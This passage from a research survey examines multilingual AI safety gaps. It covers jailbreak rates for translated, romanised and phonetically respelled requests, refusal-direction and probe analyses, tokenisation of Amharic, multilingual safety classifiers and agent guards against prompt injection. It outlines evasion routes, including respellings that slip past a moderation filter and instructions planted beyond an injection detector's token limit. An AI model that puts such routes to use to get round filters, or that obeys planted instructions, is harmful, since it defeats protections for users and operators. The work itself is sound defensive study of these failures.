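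Romanisation had the largest effect. Llama's rate in Hindi was 15% with plain translation, 48% after the round trip and 99% in Latin letters. Aya's rates in Korean were 14%, 51% and 98%.

There are two reasons to doubt figures this high. First, Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success. Their filter for incoherent replies checked language and length, so a model that misread a romanised request and wrote about something else would count as jailbroken. Machine-romanised text is easy to misread. The Chinese version, for example, drops the tone marks, so many different words share one spelling. Second, the results for languages that already use Latin letters are odd. Romanising Yoruba can change little besides the accents, but Qwen's rate fell from 75% to zero, which suggests a fault in the conversion or the scoring.

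Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, found the opposite effect across 12 models and 12 South Asian languages. The attack success rate was 76% in native script, 42% in romanised text and 49% when the script alternated line by line. But most of their prompts are harmless tasks inside adversarial instructions, and "success" means the model agreed to comply in a fixed answer format. They count a malformed answer as an abstention, so a model confused by romanised text can look safer. Neither study shows how often models give harmful help in response to romanised requests.

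Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, did check whether the replies were relevant. They wrote 460 harmful requests as hypothetical scenarios in English, in a romanised mix of Hindi and English, and in the same mix with sensitive words respelled by sound, as people do with ordinary words in informal texts ("dezain" for "design"). The attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini was 10% in English, 24% in the mix and 50% with the respellings, and for Llama 3 8B it was 6%, 34% and 63%. At least 95% of the replies that were not refusals stayed on topic, so the two models interpreted the respelled words correctly and still complied.

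Respelling did not raise the rate for two weaker models, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, which had already complied with most of the mixed requests. It also added almost nothing when the attacker used a jailbreak template. But it got far more requests past a separate filter, OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged about 61% of the English requests and 7.4% of the respelled ones.

### What happens inside the models

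Ifebi and colleagues also looked for the stage at which refusal fails. A language model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers and updates that list layer by layer. Each of these internal states can be treated as a position in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. The refusal direction is the average difference between the states on harmful and harmless prompts, and the model is more likely to refuse when its state lies further along this direction. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) had reported that a direction found in one language also works in others, but that harmful and harmless prompts are harder to separate outside English.

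*Minionese* uses a close variant. It averages the states on English prompts that a model refused, subtracts the average on those it answered, and scales the result to length one to get a direction *r*. In the paper's simplified picture, the model refuses a new prompt with state *h* when *r · h*, which measures how far *h* extends along *r*, exceeds a threshold. A harmful request could then get through because the model does not detect the harm, or because it represents the harm in a form that leaves *r · h* below the threshold.

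To tell these apart, they trained a simple classifier (a probe) to label prompts as harmful or harmless from the models' internal states alone. In the top three tiers, its AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers on, even in languages where the models often complied. The clearest case is Swahili, where the probe could detect harm but Qwen and Aya failed to refuse about 95% of the requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probe fell close to chance in the later layers, so the internal states there seem to no longer encode whether a prompt is harmful.

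The team then measured the angle between the harm signal in English and the one in each of the other languages. It was 40 to 65 degrees for languages in the top tier and about 85 to 90 degrees for those in the bottom tier. A signal's component along the English direction is half its full length at 60 degrees (cos 60° = 0.5), but only a twentieth at 87 degrees (cos 87° ≈ 0.05). On this account, the refusal mechanism is intact in Zulu but gets almost no input.

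The angles probably exaggerate the difference between languages. Each probe was trained on at most 770 prompts in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, where many different directions separate the examples equally well. Two probes can therefore point in quite different directions even if the model represents harm in the same way in both languages. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody altered the states to see whether refusals came back. The probes and angles cover only plain translations. The paper's explanations for the other versions, such as mixed text disrupting how the model identifies the language, are guesses that its analysis does not test.

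### How a tokeniser splits Amharic

Many current models use byte-pair encoding, a method that builds a vocabulary of tokens from a large body of text.

1. The computer stores the text as bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and an Amharic letter takes three.
2. The algorithm finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often and merges it into a new token. In English text, "t" and "h" merge early.
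3. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full, typically at 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. Common English words become single tokens along the way.
4. The vocabulary is then fixed, and the tokeniser cuts all later text using the merges it has learned.

If the training text is mostly English, Amharic sequences are too rare to produce many merges. The Amharic greeting ሰላም ("selam") has three letters of three bytes each, in hexadecimal: E1 88 B0, E1 88 8B and E1 88 9D. A tokeniser with no Amharic merges splits the word into nine tokens, none of which corresponds to a letter or a sound. One that has learned the pair E1 88, which begins dozens of Amharic letters, produces six. With enough Amharic text, it would learn whole letters, reducing the word to three tokens, and perhaps the whole word as a single token.

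The usual measure of this is the average number of tokens per word. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, cites a first broad measurement by Petrov and colleagues from 2023, in which the same content took up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Somide's own figures cover current tokenisers. With the one OpenAI uses for GPT-5, English takes 1.22 tokens per word, Hausa 1.64, Swahili 1.87, Yoruba 2.26, Zulu 2.75 and Amharic 8.97. Amharic therefore needs 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English. (For a whole text the ratio is probably lower, because Amharic attaches many pronouns and prepositions to other words and so uses fewer words.)

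Newer tokenisers vary widely in how many tokens they need for Amharic. Llama 4 uses 3.1 times as many tokens per word as it does for English, and Google's Gemma 4 uses 2.5 times as many. Llama 3.1 needed over nine times as many for languages in the Ethiopic script, and Meta cut that to about three in Llama 4 with a larger vocabulary and far more multilingual text. The three-byte encoding therefore does not have to produce long token sequences for Amharic.

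### How splitting could weaken a defence

One possibility is that the fragments carry too little meaning. A model can learn a rich representation of a token that stands for "poison" because that token appears in thousands of relevant contexts. A fragment of an Amharic letter appears in many unrelated words, so the model has to assemble the meaning from several uninformative pieces. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) hypothesises that this weakens the link between dangerous concepts and refusals.

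A detector with a fixed token limit can check fewer words in languages that its tokeniser splits into more tokens. An injection detector that had a 512-token limit and split text as GPT-5's tokeniser does could check 512 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 420 words of English but only 512 ÷ 8.97 ≈ 57 words of Amharic. In a 150-word Amharic email, which takes about 1,350 tokens, it would miss the last 93 words, where an attacker could plant an instruction. The developer could split the email into three pieces and check each one. But if the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% of harmless emails of this length. With Gemma 4's tokeniser, the whole email would take about 420 tokens and fit in one piece.

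This cannot explain why chatbots comply with translated requests. Those requests are usually a sentence or two long, and chatbots accept many thousands of tokens.

A third route is through safety training, where the refusal examples mostly use standard spelling. A model learns what "dezain" means from the informal text in its general training. It can therefore interpret the token sequence of a respelled word, but it has never been trained to refuse it. How the tokeniser splits the word may not matter much here, because a model that processed text letter by letter, without a tokeniser, would also have seen these spellings only outside safety training.

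### Testing tokenisation as a cause

Scarce training data causes both heavy token splitting and weak safety in a language. If a training corpus contains little Amharic, the tokeniser learns few Amharic merges and the model learns little Amharic. Splitting and weak safety would therefore be correlated even if splitting did not itself weaken safety.

Romanising text changes its tokens and keeps the language, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of language and tokenisation. It can reduce splitting. The Hindi word for library, पुस्तकालय, takes 27 bytes in its own script and 10 as "pustakalay", so the romanised form can never break into more than ten tokens. But romanised Hindi is also rarer, its spelling varies, and safety datasets are less likely to contain it. If a model refuses less in romanised Hindi, any of these differences could be the reason. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report correlations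 of about 0.3 for their measures of romanisation and tokenisation, each accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation.

Aswal and Jaiswal make the strongest claim for tokenisation, calling it the root cause of the failures they found. In English, the whole-word tokens for sensitive terms contributed heavily to Llama 3 8B's refusals, while the fragments of the respelled words contributed little. But respelling a word changes how rare it is as well as how it is tokenised, and two of their other results fit poorly with the claim.

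The first comes from a probe that they trained to tell harmful English requests from ordinary ones. On respelled text, it did no better than chance at the input, was about 99% accurate from layer 7 to layer 17 of the model's 32, and fell back to chance from layer 24 on. So the model had apparently put the fragments back together within its first quarter and lost the connection to harm later. The ordinary prompts came from a different dataset, however, so the probe may partly have picked up differences in topic. They then retrained only the layers after 17, teaching the model to respond to respelled requests as it does to English ones. The attack success rate on 521 automatically respelled requests fell from 46% to 22%. Developers can therefore fix much of the fault without changing the tokeniser, although this does not prove that the fault began in the later layers.

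Comparisons between languages also suggest that tokenisation is not the main cause. In *Minionese*, Llama 3.1 failed almost completely in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, which all use Latin letters, but refused most plain requests in Korean, Arabic and Japanese. TukaBench includes human translations of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, an English test set. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe replies to 58% of these requests in Yoruba and 8% in Amharic, its lowest rate in any of the seven African languages. Anthropic does not publish its tokeniser, but few tokenisers split Yoruba into more pieces than Amharic.

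When given the same 100 requests in Amharic, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 22 and GPT-5.2 to 2. Somide lists the same tokeniser for GPT-4o and GPT-5, so OpenAI seems to have closed most of the gap while still splitting Amharic into about nine tokens per word. Llama 4 Maverick uses less than half as many tokens per Amharic word, but it gave unsafe replies to 18 of the requests in Amharic, against 7 in English. These models differ in many other ways, but a good tokeniser was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for refusing in Amharic.

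Tokenisation may do more damage to comprehension. Akinode and colleagues suggest it as the reason Amharic has a much higher rate of off-target replies than Hausa, although the two languages have about the same amount of data. Results on ordinary tasks are mixed. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models in 16 African languages and found lower accuracy where words took more tokens, but the relationship was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. Somide found no correlation for GPT-4o across 15 languages (*r* = 0.04). GPT-4o scored 59% in Amharic, where words are split into many tokens, and 37% in Wolof, which needs only about 1.9 tokens per word but has very little training text.

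*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asia, rules out script coverage as the source of its differences between languages because two multilingual tokenisers could represent every word in its 12 languages. This is weak evidence, since neither tokeniser belongs to the chat models in the benchmark. Byte-based tokenisers can represent any text, and a tokeniser that can represent a word may still split it into many pieces.

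In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) got past the safety training of three models by changing only how the text of harmful requests was split into tokens. This is the cleanest evidence that splitting *can* matter, because the language, spelling and training data stayed the same. However, the splits were chosen to defeat the model and did not appear in its training, whereas a tokeniser splits Amharic the same way every time, so a model can learn to process the result.

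Measuring how much ordinary tokenisation contributes would require training the same model several times with different tokenisers. *TokSuite* (2025) did this with 14 otherwise identical models. The choice of tokeniser affected how well they handled spelling and formatting variations in five languages, and the byte-level models were more robust to multilingual noise. But *TokSuite* measures ability rather than refusal, and no published study seems to have given such a set of models the same safety training and then compared how often they refuse in Amharic.

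## Safety classifiers tested on labelled multilingual data

A safety classifier can stop a translated or respelled request before it reaches the chatbot, so the chatbot's own weak refusals matter less where the classifier works well. Researchers can test a classifier on its own, without interpreting chatbot replies, by collecting texts in several languages, labelling each one harmful or harmless, and comparing the classifier's output with the labels.

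The labels can still be wrong. A translated text usually keeps the label of its English original, even if the translation has lost the harmful meaning. For texts that were not translated, native speakers do not always agree on what counts as harmful.

### One threshold, two languages

The table shows an invented classifier that scores texts from 0 to 1 and flags those above a threshold, and two ways its scores might change in Swahili. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

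| Threshold | English | Swahili, scores shifted down | Swahili, scores overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97%, 15% | 90%, 5% | 90%, 40% |
| 0.5 | 90%, 5% | 65%, 1% | 70%, 15% |
| 0.7 | 65%, 1% | 30%, 0% | 45%, 5% |

An operator who chose a threshold of 0.5 based on English results would lose 20 to 25 points of recall in Swahili in either of two cases. If every Swahili score is 0.2 too low, lowering the Swahili threshold to 0.3 restores the English figures exactly. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap more in Swahili than in English, no threshold restores those figures, and catching 90% of the harmful texts means blocking 40% of the harmless ones.

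In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. Only some of the tasks concerned safety. For each model, the team found the confidence threshold above which its English answers were 95% accurate, then applied that threshold in 13 other languages. Average accuracy above the threshold was 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate roughly doubled from 5%. Outside English, the models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy.

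Resetting the threshold with only 200 labelled items per language brought average accuracy back to 94.7%. But the models were also worse at ranking their correct answers above their wrong ones. Getting back to 95% in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of their answers, compared with 85% in English, and leaving the rest to a person or another model.

The usual threshold of 0.5 may be a poor choice to begin with. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested safety classifiers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and found that F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 for both Llama Guard 3 8B and Google's ShieldGemma 9B. Some of the low recall in studies that use default settings is therefore probably fixable. (Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest separate thresholds for each language for agent guards that block too much, but have not tested the idea.)

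### Open guards on mostly translated text

In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (2026), Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared open guards on 72,229 items in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. Their company, Exstill, is developing a competing guard and a chip to run it on. The non-English items are mostly translations or adaptations of English ones. The table gives average F1 scores in percent. The third model, gpt-oss-safeguard, is an open guard from OpenAI that applies whatever policy the operator puts in its prompt.

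| Guard | Prompts, English | Prompts, other five | Replies, English | Replies, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.9 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 82.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86.3 | 83.4 | 80.8 | 79.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 56.3 | 68.1 | 60.1 |

Exstill's 4B guard came within about a point of Qwen3Guard in all four columns. The English and non-English averages come from different test sets, so small differences between them mean little. The scoring also favoured Qwen3Guard and Exstill's guard, because they can label a text "controversial" and Llama Guard 4 cannot. On each test set, Manohararajah and Thangarasa counted that label as safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score. But neither problem is likely to explain a fall of almost 20 points.

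F1 scores do not show whether a classifier missed more harmful content or wrongly flagged more harmless content. The comparison reports false-positive rates only for two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and it does not break them down by language. Llama Guard 4 flagged 7% of one set and 11% of the other, while Qwen3Guard flagged 24% and 82%. Llama Guard 4 therefore seems to flag little in general, so its low scores outside English are more likely due to falling recall, as in Meta's own test of replies.

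Code-switching affects some guards much more than others. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, ran eleven existing guards on MultiJail and on CSRT, the mixed-language version of the same 315 requests. Both sets contain only harmful requests, so false positives are impossible and F1 depends on recall alone: F1 = 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall). Working backwards from the published F1 scores gives these approximate recalls:

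| Guard | MultiJail, one language at a time | CSRT, mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 74% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 67% | 46% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 64% | 68% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63% | 39% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 40% | 46% |

Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard lost more than 20 points on mixed text. PolyGuard, a guard for 17 languages trained largely on machine-translated data, lost nothing.

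### Hate speech written by native speakers

The guards look much worse on subtler material. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used published hate-speech tests in eleven languages, with cases that native-speaking experts wrote or validated. The Hindi cases are romanised. The study measured how often each guard missed implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. It also measured how often each guard flagged harmless texts that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

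| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% | 26% | 1% | 61% |
| Spanish | 9% | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| German | 16% | 31% | 6% | 65% |
| Polish | 19% | 31% | 3% | 64% |
| Arabic | 63% | 29% | 16% | 69% |
| Hindi, romanised | 77% | 20% | 40% | 57% |

PolyGuard seems to protect Arabic speakers far better than Qwen3Guard mostly because it flags more texts. Both guards have an AUC of 0.59 in Arabic, where 0.5 is chance, so they are equally bad at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones. As in the last column of the invented table, moving the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other. Better ranking is possible, since native annotators who labelled the same Arabic cases reached 0.86 on a comparable measure. In romanised Hindi, both guards have an AUC of 0.54,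 while annotators reached 0.92.

A larger model did not help much in Arabic or romanised Hindi. Between the 0.6B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard, average AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi, while in the other nine languages it rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

Both guards also flagged a smaller share of harmless texts in romanised Hindi than in any other language, so anyone measuring only false positives would have concluded that the guards worked best for Hindi speakers.

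Comparing the best and worst of many languages exaggerates differences, because some will score worse than others by chance. When Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with 100 cases each and the same true error rate of 10%, the gap between the best and worst averaged 9.2 points. Their own test sets have only about 20 sentence templates for implicit hate in each language, so chance produces even larger gaps. If Qwen3Guard 8B worked equally well in every language, they would expect a gap of 23.5 points in missed hate, but they found a gap of 68.6 points. Its differences in false positives were no larger than chance would produce.

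These guards were built to judge requests to chatbots, and they might do better on requests than on hateful statements. The study also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as safe. Counting it as unsafe would have reduced the misses, but the 0.6B version would then have flagged between 68% and 85% of the harmless texts in each language. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and have an interest in showing that existing guards rely too much on wording. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they have released the code and the result for each case.

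### Rules drawn from regulation

Zhao and colleagues' test set, BabelSafe, takes its definition of harm from AI regulation. GPT-5 extracted rules from 17 laws, drafts and guidelines in their original languages, including the EU AI Act and Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles. For each rule, language models wrote plain requests that break it and similar requests that comply. The models then rewrote the harmful requests to look like routine professional enquiries, and wrote harmless counterparts to those. The models wrote all the requests directly in the target language, without translation.

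Five language models labelled the items, and the team kept only those where at least four agreed. When people checked samples, their individual judgements matched the labels 88% of the time on plain requests but only 73% on chatbot replies.

The table gives the results for requests in percent, over all 13 language settings together. BabelGuard is the team's own guard.

| Guard | Plain: recall | Plain: false positives | Disguised: recall | Disguised: false positives |
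|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 94 | 27 | 72 | 0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 67 | 22 | 21 | 2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 59 | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 48 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 40 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| DuoGuard 1.5B | 35 | 19 | 21 | 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
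| OpenAI moderation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BabelGuard 7B | 99 | 6 | 97 | 19 |

A recall of 4% sounds like a collapse, but it mostly reflects a difference in policy. Many of the rules concern the duties of AI developers, such as conformity assessments, record-keeping and human oversight. A guard that looks for violence and fraud has no category for a company that wants to skip a conformity assessment. The team gave gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard 7B the relevant rule with every request, while the other guards had to do without. (Llama Guard 3 1B, the judge in Gaikwad's laptop replication, did no better here than a coin toss, since it flagged harmful and harmless requests equally often.)

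The comparison also shows little about differences between languages, because Zhao and colleagues published no breakdown by language for the eleven existing guards. They did publish one for BabelGuard 7B, and its scores hardly vary by language. F1 ranges from 95% to 99% on plain requests, from 88% to 93% on disguised ones and from 62% to 68% on replies, with English in the middle or near the top each time. But none of the 13 settings is a low-resource language, and the team trained BabelGuard on the same rules and request templates that the test uses. On rules held back from training, its F1 on disguised requests was 82% with the rule supplied and 69% without it.

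### Rules for African settings

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from 155 professionals in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. These professionals wrote the questions for a Google-led project to expose failures in AI systems. For each of a subset of the English questions, Abdullahi's team had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Two other language models then wrote conversations in which the chatbot follows the rules and conversations in which it breaks them. The team used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into ten African languages. The questions draw on local knowledge, but no native speaker wrote the test texts.

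The table gives F1 in percent for the eight guards tested. In the "mixed" setting the conversation is in an African language and the rules stay in English. In the "localised" setting both are in the African language.

| Guard | English | Mixed | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
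| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Seven general-purpose models scored between 94% and 99% in English and between 65% and 81% in the localised setting. DeepSeek-3.1 scored highest of the seven there, at 80.6%.

Some of the localised scores are worse than they look. Each question produced one conversation that follows the rules and one that breaks them. If later filtering kept that even split, a guard that flagged every conversation would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. CultureGuard's F1 only matches that, and PolyGuard's is lower. PolyGuard's slight rise outside English therefore doesn't show that it works well in African languages.

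The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost 14 points when only the conversation was translated and another 30 when the rules were translated too. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that its safety training fitted English patterns too closely, but poor translation of the rules may also have contributed. An automatic measure of translation quality gave the Igbo conversations an average of 92% and the Igbo rules 43%. The team discarded any pair in which either the conversation or the rules scored 70% or less, which removed three-quarters of the Igbo pairs. Four volunteers checked 20 pairs each, in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, and nobody checked the other six languages. An operator using a guard like this one could keep the rules in English.

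Error rates also differed among the African languages. In the localised setting, the models misjudged 24% of the Swahili conversations, 32% of the Zulu ones and 44% of the Nyanja ones. The Nyanja figure is based on only 39 test items, compared with 435 for Swahili.

### What translated and native tests exaggerate or hide

Poor machine translation can make a guard look worse than it is. A harmful request that is translated into nonsense keeps its "harmful" label, and the guard is marked wrong for classifying it as safe. *SEALGuard* (2025) presents a test set of 29,604 English prompts translated into nine Southeast Asian languages. According to *SEA-Guard* (2026), Google Translate produced the translations and no human verified them.

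Translations by language models can have the opposite effect. Du and colleagues gave their 25 models the same questions translated by humans and by a language model. The models scored higher on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of test and language, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On one reading test in Tamil, the gap with English shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2. Machine translations probably stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier.

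That comparison used reading and inference questions, but the same effect may distort safety results. Average accuracy on safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the toxicity items, which people translated into Swahili and a language model translated into Tamil. Accuracy on the Swahili toxicity items fell by 37 points.

Translations corrected by fluent speakers seem to measure the language gap fairly well. In one part of SEA-SafeguardBench, annotators edited Google Translate's versions of English items. In another, native speakers wrote prompts about local subjects in both English and their own language. Tasawong and colleagues scored the guards by AUPRC, which summarises recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) over all thresholds. The average drop from English to the Southeast Asian languages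 was 5.7 points on the edited translations and 6.1 on the native prompts. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores.

Even a perfect translation of an English test misses local harms. A third part of the benchmark contains requests for content that encourages people to break local taboos. The guards scored about 36 points lower on these prompts than on the edited translations, both in English and in the local languages. Some of this drop comes from the scoring method, because guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items, and the team counted the many merely "sensitive" prompts as safe. For replies, the team counted sensitive items as harmful, and scores still fell by 21 points. The guards apparently fail to recognise the taboos in any language.

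Natively written tests also have a weakness, because their cases differ between languages. In the hate-speech tests that Sabadin and colleagues used, native annotators scored 0.99 in English but 0.70 in French, where they labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful. Guards matched or beat the annotators in French only because people disagreed about the cases.

### Supported languages and tested languages

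Qwen3Guard is described as supporting 119 languages and dialects, and it performs well in some of them. Its AUPRC on Tasawong and colleagues' edited prompts is 94.1 in English and averages 90.6 in the seven Southeast Asian languages. But it is close to chance on implicit hate in Arabic, even though Arabic has plenty of data, and its F1 in UbuntuGuard falls from 64% in English to 42% in African languages. The tests by Tasawong, Sabadin, Abdullahi and their colleagues cover 28 languages in total, so they provide no results for at least 91 of the 119.

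A shorter list of supported languages is not necessarily more reliable. PolyGuard's 17 languages include Arabic and Hindi, though listing Hindi does not specify which script is covered. Meta does not list Chinese among Llama Guard 4's supported languages, but the classifier did about as well in Chinese as in French, German, Spanish and Portuguese, which are listed. *CREST* (2025) offers "universal" guardrails, but its detailed results cover 11 low-resource languages, all on translated data.

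*IndicGuard* (2026) reports a more even result, with an average F1 of about 88% across 11 languages and little variation between them. The developers ran this test themselves. They also take the similar F1 scores for prompts and replies as evidence of a well-calibrated threshold, but this does not follow, because similar F1 scores can come from very different error rates. Suppose a guard is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts in each of two languages. If it catches 80 harmful texts and wrongly flags 2 harmless ones in the first language, and catches 98 and wrongly flags 25 in the second, its F1 is about 88% in both.

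## Prompt injection: detectors and agent guards outside English

Since a planted instruction need not be harmful in itself, catching it falls to injection detectors and agent guards.

Prompt injection can involve three languages. The planted text may be in one, the user's request in another, and the detector or guard's training data mostly in a third. Most studies vary only one or two of these, so findings that seem to conflict are often about different things.

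### The same actions with a translated request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger built LinguaGuardBench (October 2026) to isolate the effect of the language of the user's request. It uses 1,220 recorded steps from agents in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack environments. At each step the agent is about to make a tool call, labelled safe (868 steps) or unsafe (352). The steps come from only 58 user requests.

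Gemini 3.8 Flash translated those requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, leaving file names, dates and amounts unchanged. Everything else was byte-identical, including the planted instructions, the agent's own notes and the proposed tool call. The correct verdict is therefore the same in every language. If a guard allows a payment when the request is in English but blocks it when the request is in Amharic, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

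Verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to language, so there are two kinds of control. Six sets of English rewordings (with typos, for example, or in a terse or very polite style) show how much wording matters. A placebo, which only adds a space at the end and removes double spaces, shows how often a guard changes its verdict for no good reason at all. The main measure subtracts this noise:

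placebo-adjusted flip rate = % of verdicts that change under translation − % that change under the placebo

Subtracting the placebo rate makes a large difference for some guards. GLM 5.2 changed 6.5% of its verdicts when the request was in Turkish, but it also changed 6.1% on the placebo, which leaves 0.4 points attributable to language. ShieldAgent, a 7B model trained to judge agents, changed 12.1% in Swahili and only 1.6% on the placebo, which leaves 10.5 points.

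The study covers 19 guards. Most are general-purpose models instructed to act as guards, and four were trained specifically for the job. The table gives the average placebo-adjusted flip rate, in percentage points, for guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

| Guards under 13B | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
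| Four purpose-built guards | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The median guard rises from 1.2 points in French to 3.5 in Amharic, so one or two outliers do not account for the overall rise from 1.5 to 4.4. Differences in wording explain little of the rise. Rewording the English changed the results of general models by at most 1.4 points. It changed ShieldAgent's by 3.5 points, less than half the average change that translation caused in that model.

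The purpose-built guards were the most sensitive to language. Narrow training on English data may explain this, but the guards also differ from the general models in many other ways.

### Missed attacks and blocked errands

When translation changes a guard's verdict, the new verdict can be the correct one. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of harmless steps in English and 4 to 8 percentage points fewer in every other language, with little or no loss of recall. Judging whether translation makes a guard worse therefore requires looking at false positives and false negatives separately. The table shows both rates for a selection of guards, in percent for English and as the change in percentage points for Amharic.

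| Guard | Recall, English | Change in Amharic | False positives, English | Change in Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 77.3 | +1.7 | 29.8 | +1.3 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B (purpose-built) | 89.2 | +0.3 | 7.1 | +1.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0 | −7.4 | 17.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.4 | +1.4 | 26.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 30.3 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 | +0.2 |
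| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7 | +1.7 | 33.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Across the five languages, only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had a statistically significant loss of recall. Nemotron Nano 9B lost recall in all five. In Amharic it lost 7.4 points, missing 26 more of the 352 unsafe steps. Guards of 12 to 30 billion parameters had no significant loss, but most of them blocked more harmless steps. Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked about 43 more of the 868 harmless steps in Amharic. Size only roughly predicts which error grows, since TS-Guard is small but mostly overblocked, and Qwen 3.8 27B hardly changed.

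The guards with the largest shifts were already poor in English. Nemotron Nano 9B missed 46% of the attacks in English and Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked a third of the harmless steps, so the change of language added relatively little to their errors. The result for TS-Guard matters more to someone choosing a guard, because it was the best small guard in English. Its false-positive rate rose from 7.1% in English to 10.7% in German, and its miss rate rose by 2.6 percentage points.

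The error rates of the largest commercial models barely changed across languages. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by at most half a point on either error rate in German, French and Turkish. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not run it or GLM 5.2 in Swahili or Amharic, so Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only frontier guard with results in a low-resource language. Its results did not change at all, because it was judging only the agent's record. When the researchers hid the user's request from it, it returned the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons on the original wording. Its scores therefore don't measure how well it understands a request in Amharic.

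Judging the record alone works on this benchmark, but a guard can detect some attacks only by checking the user's request. For example, if a user asks for her work emails to be forwarded to one address and a planted instruction substitutes another, the guard needs the request to detect the change. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the strongest defence Google DeepMind tested for its Gemini models was a classifier that compares the agent's tool call with the user's request and is not given the retrieved text. This protects the classifier from most planted instructions but makes the language of the request far more important, and Google published no systematic tests in languages other than English.

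### Why translation changes a verdict

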